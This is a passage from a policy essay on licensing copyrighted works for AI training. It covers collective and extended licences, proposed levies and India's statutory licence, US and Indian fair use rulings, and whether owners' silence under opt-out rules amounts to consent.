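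CLA first planned the British licence for the third quarter of 2025, but Tobitt (2026), in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*, reports that CLA's partner society for publishers didn't begin asking them to opt in until March 2026. The two societies behind the scheme represent more than 4,500 publishers and about 130,000 authors, but these totals cover everyone who could join, whether or not they have. DACS has stayed out so far. A picture can appear on a book cover, inside the book or in somebody else's photograph, and DACS says it can't work out which uses to license unless developers disclose where they found the images.

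CLA has made more progress with the use of AI tools at work. Since May 2025 its business licence has let employees put certain publications into prompts, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use*. In June 2026 CLA and its Australian counterpart, Copyright Agency, agreed to exchange rights for this purpose (Copyright Agency, 2026). Copyright Agency was still consulting its members about licences for developing models. Denmark's society also began with schools and workplaces.

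So societies can gather permissions, and specialised companies will pay for them. But Songfox and Klangio need music for narrow products, and none of these four licences has a named customer that trains large general-purpose models.

### Why so few developers have signed

European governments described a similar situation in 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Policy questionnaire regarding lessons learned on Article 15 of the CDSM Directive* (2025) gives 20 countries' answers on AI licensing, in a draft summary by the Danish presidency. Half knew of no licences for generative AI, and the rest reported either early talks or some agreements, mostly in music and the press. Four governments said the deals they knew of were individual. A few mentioned collective licences, either signed or forthcoming, but none reported an AI licence with extended effect. Some collecting societies said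 that AI companies had never approached them, or that their own attempts to negotiate had failed. One government blamed the lack of a licensing market on AI companies' unwillingness to negotiate.

These answers probably understate the number of deals, since many are confidential and governments relied partly on what rightholders told them. They are also a year old. Still, they are not evidence of strong demand for collective licences among developers.

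Supporters of opt-in reply that developers won't pay for something they can take for free. DACS has about 200,000 high-quality images, including some from the Andy Warhol Foundation that are not available anywhere else. It told the Lords that no AI company had been interested in paying for them. Many of the image-generation companies it spoke to about copyright licences preferred to wait for the outcome of the British government's consultation on AI and copyright. Newton-Rex said he knew of investors who had turned down companies because they paid for training data and would have to compete with others that didn't. On this view, the lack of licences results from the current rules, so it isn't evidence against changing them.

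That is plausible but hard to test. Britain has no exception for commercial training, so in principle developers there already need permission, yet CLA still had no named customer in March 2026. Supporters can answer that the government spent more than a year suggesting it might weaken the law, and that companies can train abroad. If the second answer is right, an opt-in rule in one country might produce few licences there, however clear it was. Reema Selhi of DACS told the Lords that Australia's decision to rule out an exception had, anecdotally, "really encouraged licensing", but within a year Australia was considering an opt-out again.

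The Council of the European Union survey also gives advocates of extended licensing reason for caution. Most governments were open to it if it was voluntary and limited to particular sectors. But four reported that their collecting societies supported it while large and small rightholders opposed it, particularly because it relies on an opt-out. In another country, almost everyone consulted opposed it. Elsewhere, rightholders strongly preferred extended or even mandatory licences. Voluntary licences avoid this conflict but cover fewer works.

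### Does permission favour the biggest companies?

The main objection to opt-in is that it would turn training data into a market for large companies. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that licensing happens between the largest developers and the largest rightholders, and that even a well-functioning market couldn't reach most of the material in a training set. Licensing deals fit this description. In October 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) listed the newspaper group Reach and the broadcaster CNN as Google's newest AI news partners.

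Licensing training data can also be expensive. Newton-Rex told the Lords that HarperCollins had licensed books to AI companies for $5,000 per book. OpenAI trained its first GPT model, a tiny one by today's standards, on 7,087 self-published books, which would have cost about $35 million to license at that rate. Books3, a pirated collection of almost 200,000 books that several companies used, would have cost nearly $1 billion. Only a few developers could pay that, and those developers have already trained on such books without paying.

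Collective licences are the best option for small owners. CLA's general counsel, Serena Dederding, said they would help authors and publishers who lack the information, means or bargaining power to negotiate alone. They can also help small developers, and both customers in the table are young companies. A fee based on revenue, like the one Stability AI agreed for 800,000 songs, would let a start-up pay little until it earned something. If opt-in bound every competitor, it would also remove the disadvantage that worried Newton-Rex's investors.

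The reply doesn't work for people who have no society to join. Biga objects that developers would need a licence for "every single piece of content", which is nearly true of forum posts, reviews and abandoned blogs. Under opt-in, most of this material would go unused. Newton-Rex and the Creators' Rights Alliance would accept that, since they think nobody should use a work without its owner's agreement. But many of those owners might not have minded, and they would earn nothing from a refusal made on their behalf. Professional authors, illustrators and musicians have much more to lose from training without permission, and they are also the people a society could realistically ask.

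## The case for use without permission, paid or unpaid

Some reformers would let developers train on the open web without permission in return for a payment that creators share, because an opt-in rule would leave much of the web unused. Defenders of free use would require no payment and would apply copyright only to what the finished model produces. Under both proposals, owners could not refuse to have their work used for training.

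### Paying creators without asking them

Under current EU law, a developer's copyright duties begin when it copies a work. A proposal Open Future published on 10 November 2026 would instead have them begin when a company commercially supplies access to a model on the EU market. The company would owe money if the model was trained on publicly available content, regardless of where the company was based or where it had trained the model.

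The company would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from model access into a single European fund. In return, owners could no longer use Article 4 reservations to keep publicly available works out of training. Most of the fund would go to creators and other rightholders through CMOs, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers that they could not sign away. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public service media, because they look after much of the material that developers use.

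Under the scheme, researchers and people who release open-source models would owe nothing unless somebody sold access to the model. The scheme wouldn't cover works behind paywalls, so their owners could still refuse or sell licences. It also wouldn't cover chatbots that look up articles to answer questions.

The payment depends on sales in Europe, so a company couldn't avoid it by training in Virginia. The main weakness of national extended licences is that companies can avoid them by training elsewhere. But the novelist who has reserved the stories on her website would lose the protection of that reservation. To keep them out of training, she would have to put them behind a paywall or some other barrier, and she would lose readers. Open Future describes this as keeping control through access, but that control is of little use to an unknown writer.

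Open Future has not settled the rate, the size of the shares or the exact treatment of open models. It also has to decide how to charge companies that build a model into another product, such as a search engine, and never sell access to the model separately. It consulted the developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs on the proposal, but takes sole responsibility for it.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called for a European levy in March. Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) quotes his plan to charge every commercial provider of AI models in Europe, including foreign companies, a levy on its revenue. Providers would gain protection from liability for training on material accessible online. According to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, Mensch also complained that the opt-out rules hold European developers back while Chinese companies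 take European content freely.

Mensch's fund would invest in new content and support Europe's cultural sectors. An author whose stories had trained a model would benefit only if the fund backed her next project, so the scheme is closer to an arts subsidy than to payment for use. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* calls it "less a peace treaty than a compulsory purchase order". Mistral says the levy would complement direct licensing deals, but a developer with legal protection would have little reason to license anything it could already access, though it might still pay for archives behind paywalls.

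Legal scholars had already been working on similar ideas. In *Win-Win* (2025), Martin Senftleben of the University of Amsterdam argues for removing copyright obstacles to training while ensuring that authors are paid. He has favoured charging companies when they put generative systems on the market, because a charge on training would penalise those that train in Europe. Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia, in *The forgotten creator* (2024), propose a statutory licence for commercial training, with a right to payment that authors cannot waive. They base it on human rights, which protect both access to culture and science and authors' interest in earning from their work. *Remuneration for AI Training* (2026), a chapter in a handbook that Senftleben co-edited, examines such payments as a way to support human journalism.

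The idea also has some support in the European Parliament. A report it released in December 2025 endorsed statutory licensing as "welfare-superior", meaning better for society overall, according to PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Report Endorses Compulsory Copyright Licensing for AI Training* (2025). In a separate report, Axel Voss, a German member, concluded that a remuneration mechanism was necessary because of unequal market power and the risk of exclusion from deals, according to Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright*.

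A voluntary scheme would be unlikely to raise much. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* discusses a Dutch language model that uses only licensed material and has, in effect, "reinvented a levy by contract". Large commercial developers have the revenue to make such a scheme worthwhile, but they would never join voluntarily.

### What a levy might pay

Suppose companies earn €20 billion a year selling access to AI models in the EU. According to European Business Magazine, Mensch suggested a levy of 1 to 1.5 per cent. The table below uses 1 per cent, and all the other figures are invented.

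| Step | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Levy | 1 per cent of €20 billion | €200 million |
| Cost of collecting and dividing it | 10 per cent of the levy | €20 million |
| Libraries, archives and other stewards | 25 per cent of the remaining €180 million | €45 million |
| Publishers, record companies and other firms | Half of the remaining €135 million | €67.5 million |
| Authors and performers | The other half | €67.5 million |
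| Each author or performer | Equal shares among 3 million people | €22.50 |

At 1.5 per cent, each person would get €33.75. The Norwegian state pays about €4 million a year for newspaper text alone. The EU has roughly 80 times Norway's population, so the same spending per head would come to about €320 million a year, more than this levy raises for text, music and pictures together. Norway's price reflects cultural policy as much as the market, so it isn't a strict benchmark, but it suggests that 1 per cent is low.

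Equal shares are cheap to administer, but someone who once published a poem would receive as much as a novelist with thirty books. A collective management organisation could instead base shares on sales or library loans. To pay people for actual use in training, it would need developers to list the works they used.

### India's mandatory licence

India has come closest to a statutory licence designed for AI. In December 2025 a government committee proposed giving developers the right to train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, with no opt-out for owners. According to IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI Copyright Licensing* (2025), the committee rejected free exceptions and voluntary licensing in favour of royalties based on a share of revenue. Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India* reports that a new body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would handle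 the royalties.

A developer would pay only after commercialising its model. This helps start-ups, but a company that used a model internally for years might never owe anything, depending on how the law defined commercialisation. Bot Populi's *Who Pays for the Commons* also criticises the proposal for paying registered rightholders and leaving out projects such as Wikipedia. Open Future's share for stewards is meant to cover such projects.

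The government planned to publish a second paper about two months later and then, probably, to amend the Copyright Act. By October 2026 the committee had gone quiet without producing that paper, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The licence is still a proposal.

Both technology and creative groups have opposed the plan. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented as a member of the committee, preferring a mining exception with an opt-out. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative-sector organisations, says the United States government and the creative community also opposed the plan. The coalition was writing to Australia's prime minister, whose government is considering statutory licensing, extended licensing and licensing quotas.

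It told him that creators would receive a "miniscule fraction" of the value of their work and that voluntary licensing would cease. Two weeks earlier, the News/Media Alliance (2026) and other rightholders' groups had written to him to object to reported plans for a safe harbour, under which developers would escape liability by paying into a pool or reaching a set number of deals. Both letters come from organisations whose members sell licences or hope to. The prediction that voluntary licensing would cease is still plausible for any work the scheme covers, because a developer won't normally pay more than the statutory price.

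### The three-step test

International treaties limit how far a country can remove a copyright owner's right to refuse. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, contains the three-step test, which confines exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the author's interests. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement and the two 1996 copyright treaties contain versions of the same test. The Digital Creators Coalition alleges that Australia's proposals would breach those three agreements.

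A licence covering every lawfully accessed work is hard to call a special case, because a World Trade Organization panel held in 2000 that an exception must be clearly defined and narrow. Supporters can answer that training is a single, well-defined purpose, but a licence for that purpose would still cover almost everything ever published.

The bigger problem is the next step, where the panel asked whether a use competes with the ways owners normally earn money from their works, including ways likely to become important. Every licence a newspaper or record company sells for AI training makes it easier to argue that such licensing has become normal.

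Payment is the usual reply to the treaty objection, but it mainly helps with the last step of the test. The diplomats who drafted the test in 1967 discussed photocopying as an example. They thought companies might be allowed to make a fairly large number of copies if they paid equitable remuneration. But if copying conflicted with normal exploitation of the work, it was not permitted at all, even with payment.

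So the defenders of a levy also have to show that selling training licences is not a normal way of earning from the works covered. They have a good argument for forum posts and obscure blogs, which nobody licenses individually or is likely to. Open Future's exclusion of paywalled works helps, because the owners with the most to sell can keep selling. India's licence is harder to defend, since a developer could buy an ordinary newspaper subscription and rely on that as lawful access. Advocate General Szpunar thinks that even the EU's unpaid exception passes the test, but that exception lets owners refuse.

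A fund that pays only local creators may also conflict with copyright treaties, which generally require countries to treat foreign authors no worse than their own. The Digital Creators Coalition says a fund only for Australians would breach that rule in Australia's trade agreement with the United States. Mensch's European cultural fund could meet a similar objection, since it would give the money to European projects even though the models would also be trained on American works.

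A levy also changes the records that are needed. To calculate it, the fund needs companies' accounts and evidence that they trained on public content, as practically every developer of a large model has. Developers no longer have to find reservations or show that they respected them. That saves a lot of work, but an author who receives €22.50 can't tell from the payment whether any model trained on her stories. A developer with legal protection has less to fear from publishing its sources, though it may still want to hide them from competitors.

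### Training without consent or payment

Copyright protects an author's expression but leaves facts, ideas and general style free for anyone to use. Defenders of free use argue that training takes mostly what copyright doesn't protect. The computer copies a story to adjust the model's weights, nobody reads the copy, and the story usually has only a tiny effect on a model that learns from billions of texts. If the model later reproduces the story, the author can sue over that output.

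American courts consider this argument under the fair use doctrine. They weigh the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market. A developer has a better case if its use is "transformative", meaning it has a new purpose or character.

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI developers on the use of books for training. In Bartz v Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that training a language model on books was highly transformative and a fair use. He did not excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library of pirated books, and the company later settled with the authors. In Kadrey v Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not produced adequate evidence of market harm. He thought authors with better evidence would often win, because a model could flood the market with competing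 books without copying their sentences.

Chhabria's point is a serious problem for the idea that the law need only deal with outputs. If a model learns from a thousand romance novels and then produces cheap new ones, the original authors may lose sales even if they have no output to sue over.

The first appeal ruling also went against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions, which are free of copyright. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, taking many of the questions from headnotes, short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas held that Ross's use of 2,243 headnotes was not fair. Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* describes this as the first time a US court had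 reached a conclusion on fair use and AI training data.

The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed the decision in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

Ross never showed its users a headnote, so a test based only on copied outputs would have cleared it. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Bibas counted this in Ross's favour when he considered the amount copied. He gave more weight to the threat Ross posed to Westlaw and to Thomson Reuters' chance of selling its data for AI training.

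The Ross decision doesn't settle the cases against chatbots. Ross's system was not generative, as the judges themselves stressed. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, also points out that headnotes involve relatively little creativity and that Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with a novel. Lawyers still expect other litigants to test the reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

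A New York federal court is considering the same questions in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) argues that training is profoundly transformative and that judges should assess this by what a model produces under realistic conditions. The Copyright Alliance (2026) replies in its own brief that training isn't transformative, and that knowingly using pirated sources should count heavily against a developer.

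The Alliance and Sag also disagree about lost licence fees. The Alliance says there is already a robust market for training licences. Sag answers that owners can't control markets for transformative uses, and that developers sign some deals only to get access to the material or avoid a lawsuit. Both arguments risk being circular, because whether developers need licences depends partly on whether a market exists, and vice versa. Evidence of lost sales would be a firmer basis for a decision. Sag doubts that individual copyright claims are the right way to address the broad harm of a flooded market, although he accepts that indirect substitution might count in some circumstances.

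Sag adds that licensing content at internet scale is impossible, but a levy requires no individual licences.

### ANI v OpenAI

For now, India's courts favour developers more than its government does. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi over the training of ChatGPT's models and the chatbot's answers. On 24 July 2026, after 32 hearings, Justice Amit Bansal refused to order a temporary ban. He held that OpenAI's training appeared at first sight to be fair dealing under section 52(1)(a)(i) of the Copyright Act, according to CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*. That provision covers private or personal use, "including research".

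Fair dealing is normally narrower than American fair use, because a use has to fit a purpose listed in the statute. Training a commercial chatbot does not obviously count as private use or research. Geist (2026), in *From CCH to ChatGPT*, traces a key part of the decision to the Supreme Court of Canada's 2004 CCH judgment, which interpreted "research" broadly enough to include the work of lawyers practising for profit.

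Bansal found no economic harm to ANI because he thought the agency and OpenAI worked in different sectors. He also gave weight to the public benefit of language models in education and research (The Decoder, *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win*), and thought that needing licences from many sources would make developing models unviable (Thyagarajan, *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*). But the government committee had designed its single licence to avoid that problem.

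ANI has appealed the ruling, arguing that Indian law provides for fair dealing, not fair use, and on 15 September 2026 the High Court asked OpenAI to respond, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). If the ruling stands, Indian developers will have little reason to support a licence that charges them for something they can do for free.

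Free use gives owners even less control than a levy with an exception for paywalled works. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer can buy a printed book, scan it and train on it, so an author could refuse only by not selling her work. The developer has some reason to keep receipts, because Alsup treated bought and pirated copies differently, but it doesn't need a record of every work and its terms.

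Authors would still need records of the training data to challenge a model's outputs. In an American copyright case, an author normally has to show both that the defendant had access to her work and that the results are similar. ANI could not show that ChatGPT had reproduced its articles from training, because the articles it submitted were published after OpenAI trained the models. With a list of the training data, ANI could at least have tested articles that the models were trained on.

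## Whether silence can count as consent

Under both the EU exception for text and data mining and an extended collective licence, a developer may use the works of rightholders who do nothing. Whether those rightholders have agreed depends on what their silence means. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question about government, because John Locke claimed in the seventeenth century that people consent to a government by living in its territory.

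The American philosopher A. John Simmons rejected Locke's claim in 1976 but accepted that silence is sometimes consent. In his example, a company chairman tells the board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday at 8 am instead of the usual Thursday, and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the members have tacitly consented. A summary of his paper, *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, lists five conditions:

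1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows this.
2. There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

A chairman who accepted objections only from members willing to cut off an arm would fail the last two.

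Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, also separates consent from conduct that only suggests it. Someone who would agree if asked has not yet consented. Someone who takes a benefit may owe something in return, as a person who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions, but that isn't consent either. When 84 per cent of artists in the British survey said they would license their work for AI if paid, they expressed an attitude but gave nobody a licence. A novelist who puts stories online to attract readers from search engines may owe the search engine something, but she hasn't agreed to AI training.

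### Whether owners know they have a choice

Under the EU exception, nobody asks rights holders anything. They have to learn about the exception from the news, a lawyer or a professional organisation, and then find out how to reserve their rights.

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 203 artists who share their work online, most of whom earn money from it. Of these artists, 59 per cent had never heard of robots.txt, the file that carries most reservations. After the researchers explained it to them, about three quarters said they would probably use it, so their earlier silence was a poor guide to what they wanted.

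The researchers recruited artists through professional networks and social circles, and 83 per cent of the sample had taken some action against AI. Most of that group used Glaze, a tool that members of the research team had helped to develop, which alters images to make them less useful for AI training. These artists probably knew more than most, so 59 per cent may be too low for artists in general. But only a quarter of the sample lived in Europe, and the question was about a file, so an artist could know that EU law lets her refuse without knowing what the file is called.

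Silence from a large publisher is closer to consent than silence from an illustrator who works alone. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *forms and conditions*, apparent consent may not bind people who are ignorant of crucial facts through no negligence of their own. A newspaper group with a legal department can hardly claim such ignorance in 2026, but the illustrator can.

The philosopher Joseph Raz sets a stricter test, quoted in *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*. He counts doing nothing as consent only if the person believes it will change what somebody else is entitled to do. The silence of an owner who knows about reservations but never gets round to making one would probably fail this test.

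Rightsholders are more likely to know about an extended licence, at least in theory, because a collecting society has to publicise it. There seems to be no comparable survey of non-members. The European Commission found in 2021 that few non-members claimed the money societies owed them, which suggests that many didn't know about the licence, though some may have thought the amount too small to bother with. Societies have to look for non-members anyway to pay them. If they looked before the licence began, they could tell those they found about the right to withdraw while it still mattered.

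### Deadlines and ways to object

The chairman gives the board a short but definite time to answer, but Article 4 sets no period for owners to reserve their rights. In practice the deadline is the moment a crawler fetches the page, and the owner doesn't know when that will be. If she publishes a story on Monday and adds a reservation on Friday, a developer may have copied it on Wednesday. So the opt-out fails the conditions about timing even for owners who know the law well.

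Article 12 lets non-members withdraw from an extended licence at any time, but a withdrawal made after training begins protects a work only from later models. A collecting society could fix this by announcing which model the developer plans to train and when training will start, and by keeping non-members' works out until they have had time to respond.

Objecting is also harder than the two lines of robots.txt suggest. In the artist survey, 38 people had their own websites and already knew about the file, but 27 of them had never used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine said they had no control over it. Liu and colleagues then checked 1,182 websites belonging to members of two American artists' associations. These are four of the hosting services they used:

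| Hosting service | Share of the artists' sites | What the artist can change | Sites that refuse AI crawlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | 20.7% | A switch for AI crawlers | 17% |
| ArtStation | 20.4% | Nothing | 0% |
| Wix (paid version) | 9.3% | The whole file | 0% |
| Carbonmade | 1.5% | Nothing | 100% |

An artist on ArtStation and an artist on Carbonmade may have the same opinion of AI, but a crawler finds a refusal only on the Carbonmade site. The paid version of Wix gives artists full control over robots.txt, but none of them had used it, so access to the file isn't enough to get artists to record a preference.

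A withdrawal is easier for most people. One message to the society can cover a work wherever copies of it appear, including on sites the author can't edit. But an author who wants to refuse licences in several countries has to write to a society in each.

### Who sets the opt-out

Lawenda studied websites in five European countries and found that few refused AI training. Platform defaults had set between 15 and 78 per cent of the refusals, depending on the country, and Carbonmade's artists are an extreme case of this pattern. The study compared each site's robots.txt with the standard files that website platforms and hosting companies write, and looked for identical files on different sites.

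Most of the Czech and Slovak refusals come from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Archived copies of 25 shops show that, between August and September 2026, 23 gained a line refusing training. It is very unlikely that their owners all decided on this separately in the same few weeks. Lawenda opened a trial shop and found the refusal already selected. Without Shoptet's standard file, the Czech refusal rate would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 per cent.

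Settings that are on by default apply to 60 to 95 per cent of a platform's sites, while those that owners must switch on apply to at most 2.1 per cent. Squarespace's switch is on at 0.19 per cent of its live sites in the five countries, compared with 17 per cent of the American artists' sites. The two studies cover different years and different people, but a difference this large suggests that owners with more at stake are more likely to find the switch. We can't infer from it what the remaining owners want, and some may like the idea of appearing in AI search.

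These defaults complicate the view that silence isn't consent, because a shopkeeper who leaves Shoptet's setting alone hasn't deliberately refused either. To opt out under Article 4, rightholders must reserve the use "expressly", and it is legally unsettled whether a platform's default is enough. In the LAION case, the Hamburg appeal court treated a picture agency's reservation as the photographer's own because the agency held a licence from him. A company that only supplies shop software has a weaker claim to speak for whoever owns the pictures in the shop.

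Still, a mistaken refusal does less harm than a mistaken permission, because the owner can reverse a refusal later. That is a good reason to treat default refusals as valid, whether or not they reflect the owner's wishes. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked people who add a new domain whether to block AI crawlers. This kind of question comes closest to the chairman's question, and platforms could easily ask it when somebody opens an account.

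Lawenda's rates are probably too low because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl, whose crawler rarely records sites that block it. To measure the gap, Lawenda also drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak national registry. Of the sites that responded, 4.30 per cent refused training, compared with 2.94 per cent on the Common Crawl list, so the list missed about a third of the refusals. Platform defaults accounted for 30 per cent of the refusals in the random sample, compared with 71 per cent on the list. Estimates based on Common Crawl will therefore overstate both how many owners have stayed silent and the share of refusals that come from platform defaults.

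### What refusing costs

A publisher that blocks AI crawlers may lose readers. In *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, Zhao and Berman (2025) studied 30 large news sites, 24 of which blocked AI crawlers at some point. They compared changes in traffic at each blocking site with those at sites that had not yet blocked or never did. In the first version of the paper, they reported that total visits fell by 23 per cent and visits by people fell by 14 per cent.

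A later version estimates the loss at about 7 per cent within six weeks. Estimates from three separate sources of traffic data are similar, but only one is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and the panel that records only human visits is too small for a precise estimate. After about 20 weeks the effect is no longer statistically significant. Zhao and Berman also found no loss among news sites ranked 101 to 500 by traffic.

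The fall may be real, since 19 of the 24 sites changed nothing else in their robots.txt files and randomly chosen dates didn't produce a similar drop, but it is hard to explain. The paper suggests that chatbots mentioned the blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them directly. But blocking a crawler doesn't undo a model's earlier training on a newspaper, and chatbots sent publishers little traffic before May 2024, when the main analysis ends. Some crawlers on the study's list look up answers for users instead of collecting training data, so the study can't separate the effect of refusing training from the effect of refusing both training and lookups.

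Even if the 7 per cent figure is right, a temporary loss of that size is unwelcome but not "extremely detrimental", which is Simmons's phrase. A novelist with a few hundred visitors a month would lose almost nothing. Withdrawing from an extended licence usually means giving up only a share of the fee. A Norwegian newspaper that withdraws would also need separate permission from the other publishers to build a news service on the national library's models. That could matter to a large group, but it isn't ruinous.

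Under both rules, owners can refuse without losing much. Silence under the reservation rule falls short of consent mainly because owners may not know they have a choice, can't tell how long they have to make it, and often can't edit the sites where their work appears. Under the withdrawal rule, owners usually have an adequate way to object, and a collecting society could meet most of the other conditions by contacting them individually and announcing a deadline. Few societies do this, and EU law doesn't require it.

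### How courts have treated silence

The EU's Court of Justice applied a similar test in Soulier and Doke in 2016. Two authors, Marc Soulier and Sara Doke, had challenged a French law that let a collecting society license digital editions of out-of-print twentieth-century books. The national library listed the books in a public database, and the society gained the right to license a book if neither its author nor its publisher objected within six months.

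The Court accepted that an author's consent can be implicit, but only if the author is actually informed of the planned use and how to stop it. The French scheme didn't ensure this, so authors' failure to object did not count as consent. The Court also criticised the rules for leaving the scheme later, which required some authors to get their publisher's agreement or prove that nobody else held the digital rights.

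The judgment worried countries with extended licences. According to Axhamn, Sweden and others had relied on a passage in an earlier directive that seemed to treat these licences as a way of managing rights, not as a limitation on them. The Court, however, had treated the French law as a limitation. Article 12 of the 2019 directive then gave extended licences their own legal basis, but with a weaker duty to inform. Publicity must be effective, but societies don't have to tell each owner personally. An extended licence can therefore be lawful even though it covers people who, on the Court's 2016 reasoning, have not consented.

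The EU exception does not require consent, so neither rule legally depends on Simmons's conditions. The conditions matter for whether governments and companies can fairly describe these arrangements as voluntary.

American courts face the same issue in class actions, where a few people sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position, and those who don't opt out are normally bound by the result. In the 2000s authors and publishers sued Google for scanning millions of library books. The parties proposed a settlement that would have let Google sell access to whole out-of-print books unless their owners objected. Judge Denny Chin rejected it in March 2011, mainly because it went well beyond the dispute over scanning and gave Google rights to future uses. Notice was a lesser problem, since the parties had sent more than a million individual notices. Chin thought an opt-in version would meet many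 of the objections. Google later won the lawsuit because scanning the books and showing short extracts was ruled fair use, but it never got the right to sell the unclaimed books.

The settlement in Bartz v Anthropic, which concerned pirated books, fared better, and a federal judge approved it on 20 July 2026. AP (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. The judge rejected objections that the sum was too small and the lawyers' share too large, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) says the first payments were due by 15 November. The settlement covers Anthropic's past conduct and does not license future training.

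| | French out-of-print books | Google Books settlement | Bartz settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | An entry in a public database | Individual notices and advertising | Individual notices and a searchable list of books |
| Exit | An objection within six months, with harder conditions afterwards | Opting out, or excluding particular books | Opting out by a deadline and keeping the right to sue |
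| Effect of silence | The society could license digital editions | Google could sell access to out-of-print books | The owner gave up claims over past copying |
| Future use | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Result | The EU court ruled against it in 2016 | The judge rejected it in 2011 | The judge approved it in 2026 |

In the two American cases, a court accepted silence as consent to settle past claims, but not to license future business. An extended licence for AI training would, like the Google Books settlement, treat silence as permission for future use. But one of Chin's objections to that settlement wouldn't apply. He thought Congress should decide who looks after unclaimed books, and an extended licence requires legislation.

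Owners claimed about 91 per cent of the more than 482,000 books in the Bartz settlement, which is a high response. They could search for their titles on the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, which was possible only because the lawyers could establish which books Anthropic had downloaded. They also stood to receive $3,000 a book. A collecting society that offers €72 can't expect the same response. Since either an author or a publisher could make a claim, the figure doesn't show that 91 per cent of authors knew about the settlement. The owners of the remaining 43,000 or so books stayed silent, and most of them have probably lost a claim they didn't know they had.

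### Speaking for foreign authors and non-members

Foreign authors are the hardest to reach, and a national society has little basis for speaking for them. Axhamn says that in Sweden a society must represent a majority of the authors whose works people use in the country. That is a reasonable standard for school photocopying, but AI developers use works from around the world.

Suppose a training set contains works by 40,000 Swedish writers and 360,000 foreign writers. A society has 24,000 of the Swedish writers as members and represents 40,000 of the foreign writers through agreements with its counterparts abroad. It therefore represents 60 per cent of the Swedish writers but only 16 per cent of all the writers in the set. The society could claim to be representative by limiting the licence to Swedish works, but the licence would then leave out most of what a developer wants. Denmark did roughly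 this when it approved licences only for rightholders living in the country.

The Berne Convention forbids countries from making copyright depend on formalities such as registration, and Axhamn notes that some commentators think the Nordic licences break this rule. A Brazilian poet who has to write to a Swedish society to stop AI training on her poems seems to be completing a formality to keep a right she already had. Supporters can reply that she keeps her copyright for every other purpose and receives a fee if she does nothing, and that Nordic legislators have long considered their licences compatible with the treaties. That reply is more convincing for a photocopied page than for a model that companies will use around the world. American class actions deal with the problem by leaving many foreigners out. The Bartz class includes only books registered with the U.S. Copyright Office, so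 the many foreign authors who never register get no money but keep their claims.

Paying non-members makes an extended licence fairer, but it doesn't turn their silence into consent. The baseball player takes part in the game and enjoys it, whereas a non-member whose fee sits unclaimed in a society's account has accepted nothing. If the society finds her and she cashes the payment after reading what it is for, she has at least done something that could count as agreement. She may not hear of the licence until her first payment, so that payment should come with a simple way to opt out.

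A vote by a society's members has a similar limit. When members of Sweden's STIM voted to let it manage their AI rights, the outcome could fairly bind those who voted against it, because they had joined an organisation that makes decisions this way. STIM still asks each songwriter before licensing a song. Non-members never accepted the society's rules, so a vote may suggest what they would say, but it does not give their consent. In a footnote, Simmons quotes Jeremy Bentham's reply to a judge who had said that people were bound only by laws that had the "virtual consent" of the whole kingdom, in which Bentham asked whether that consent was "real or imaginary".

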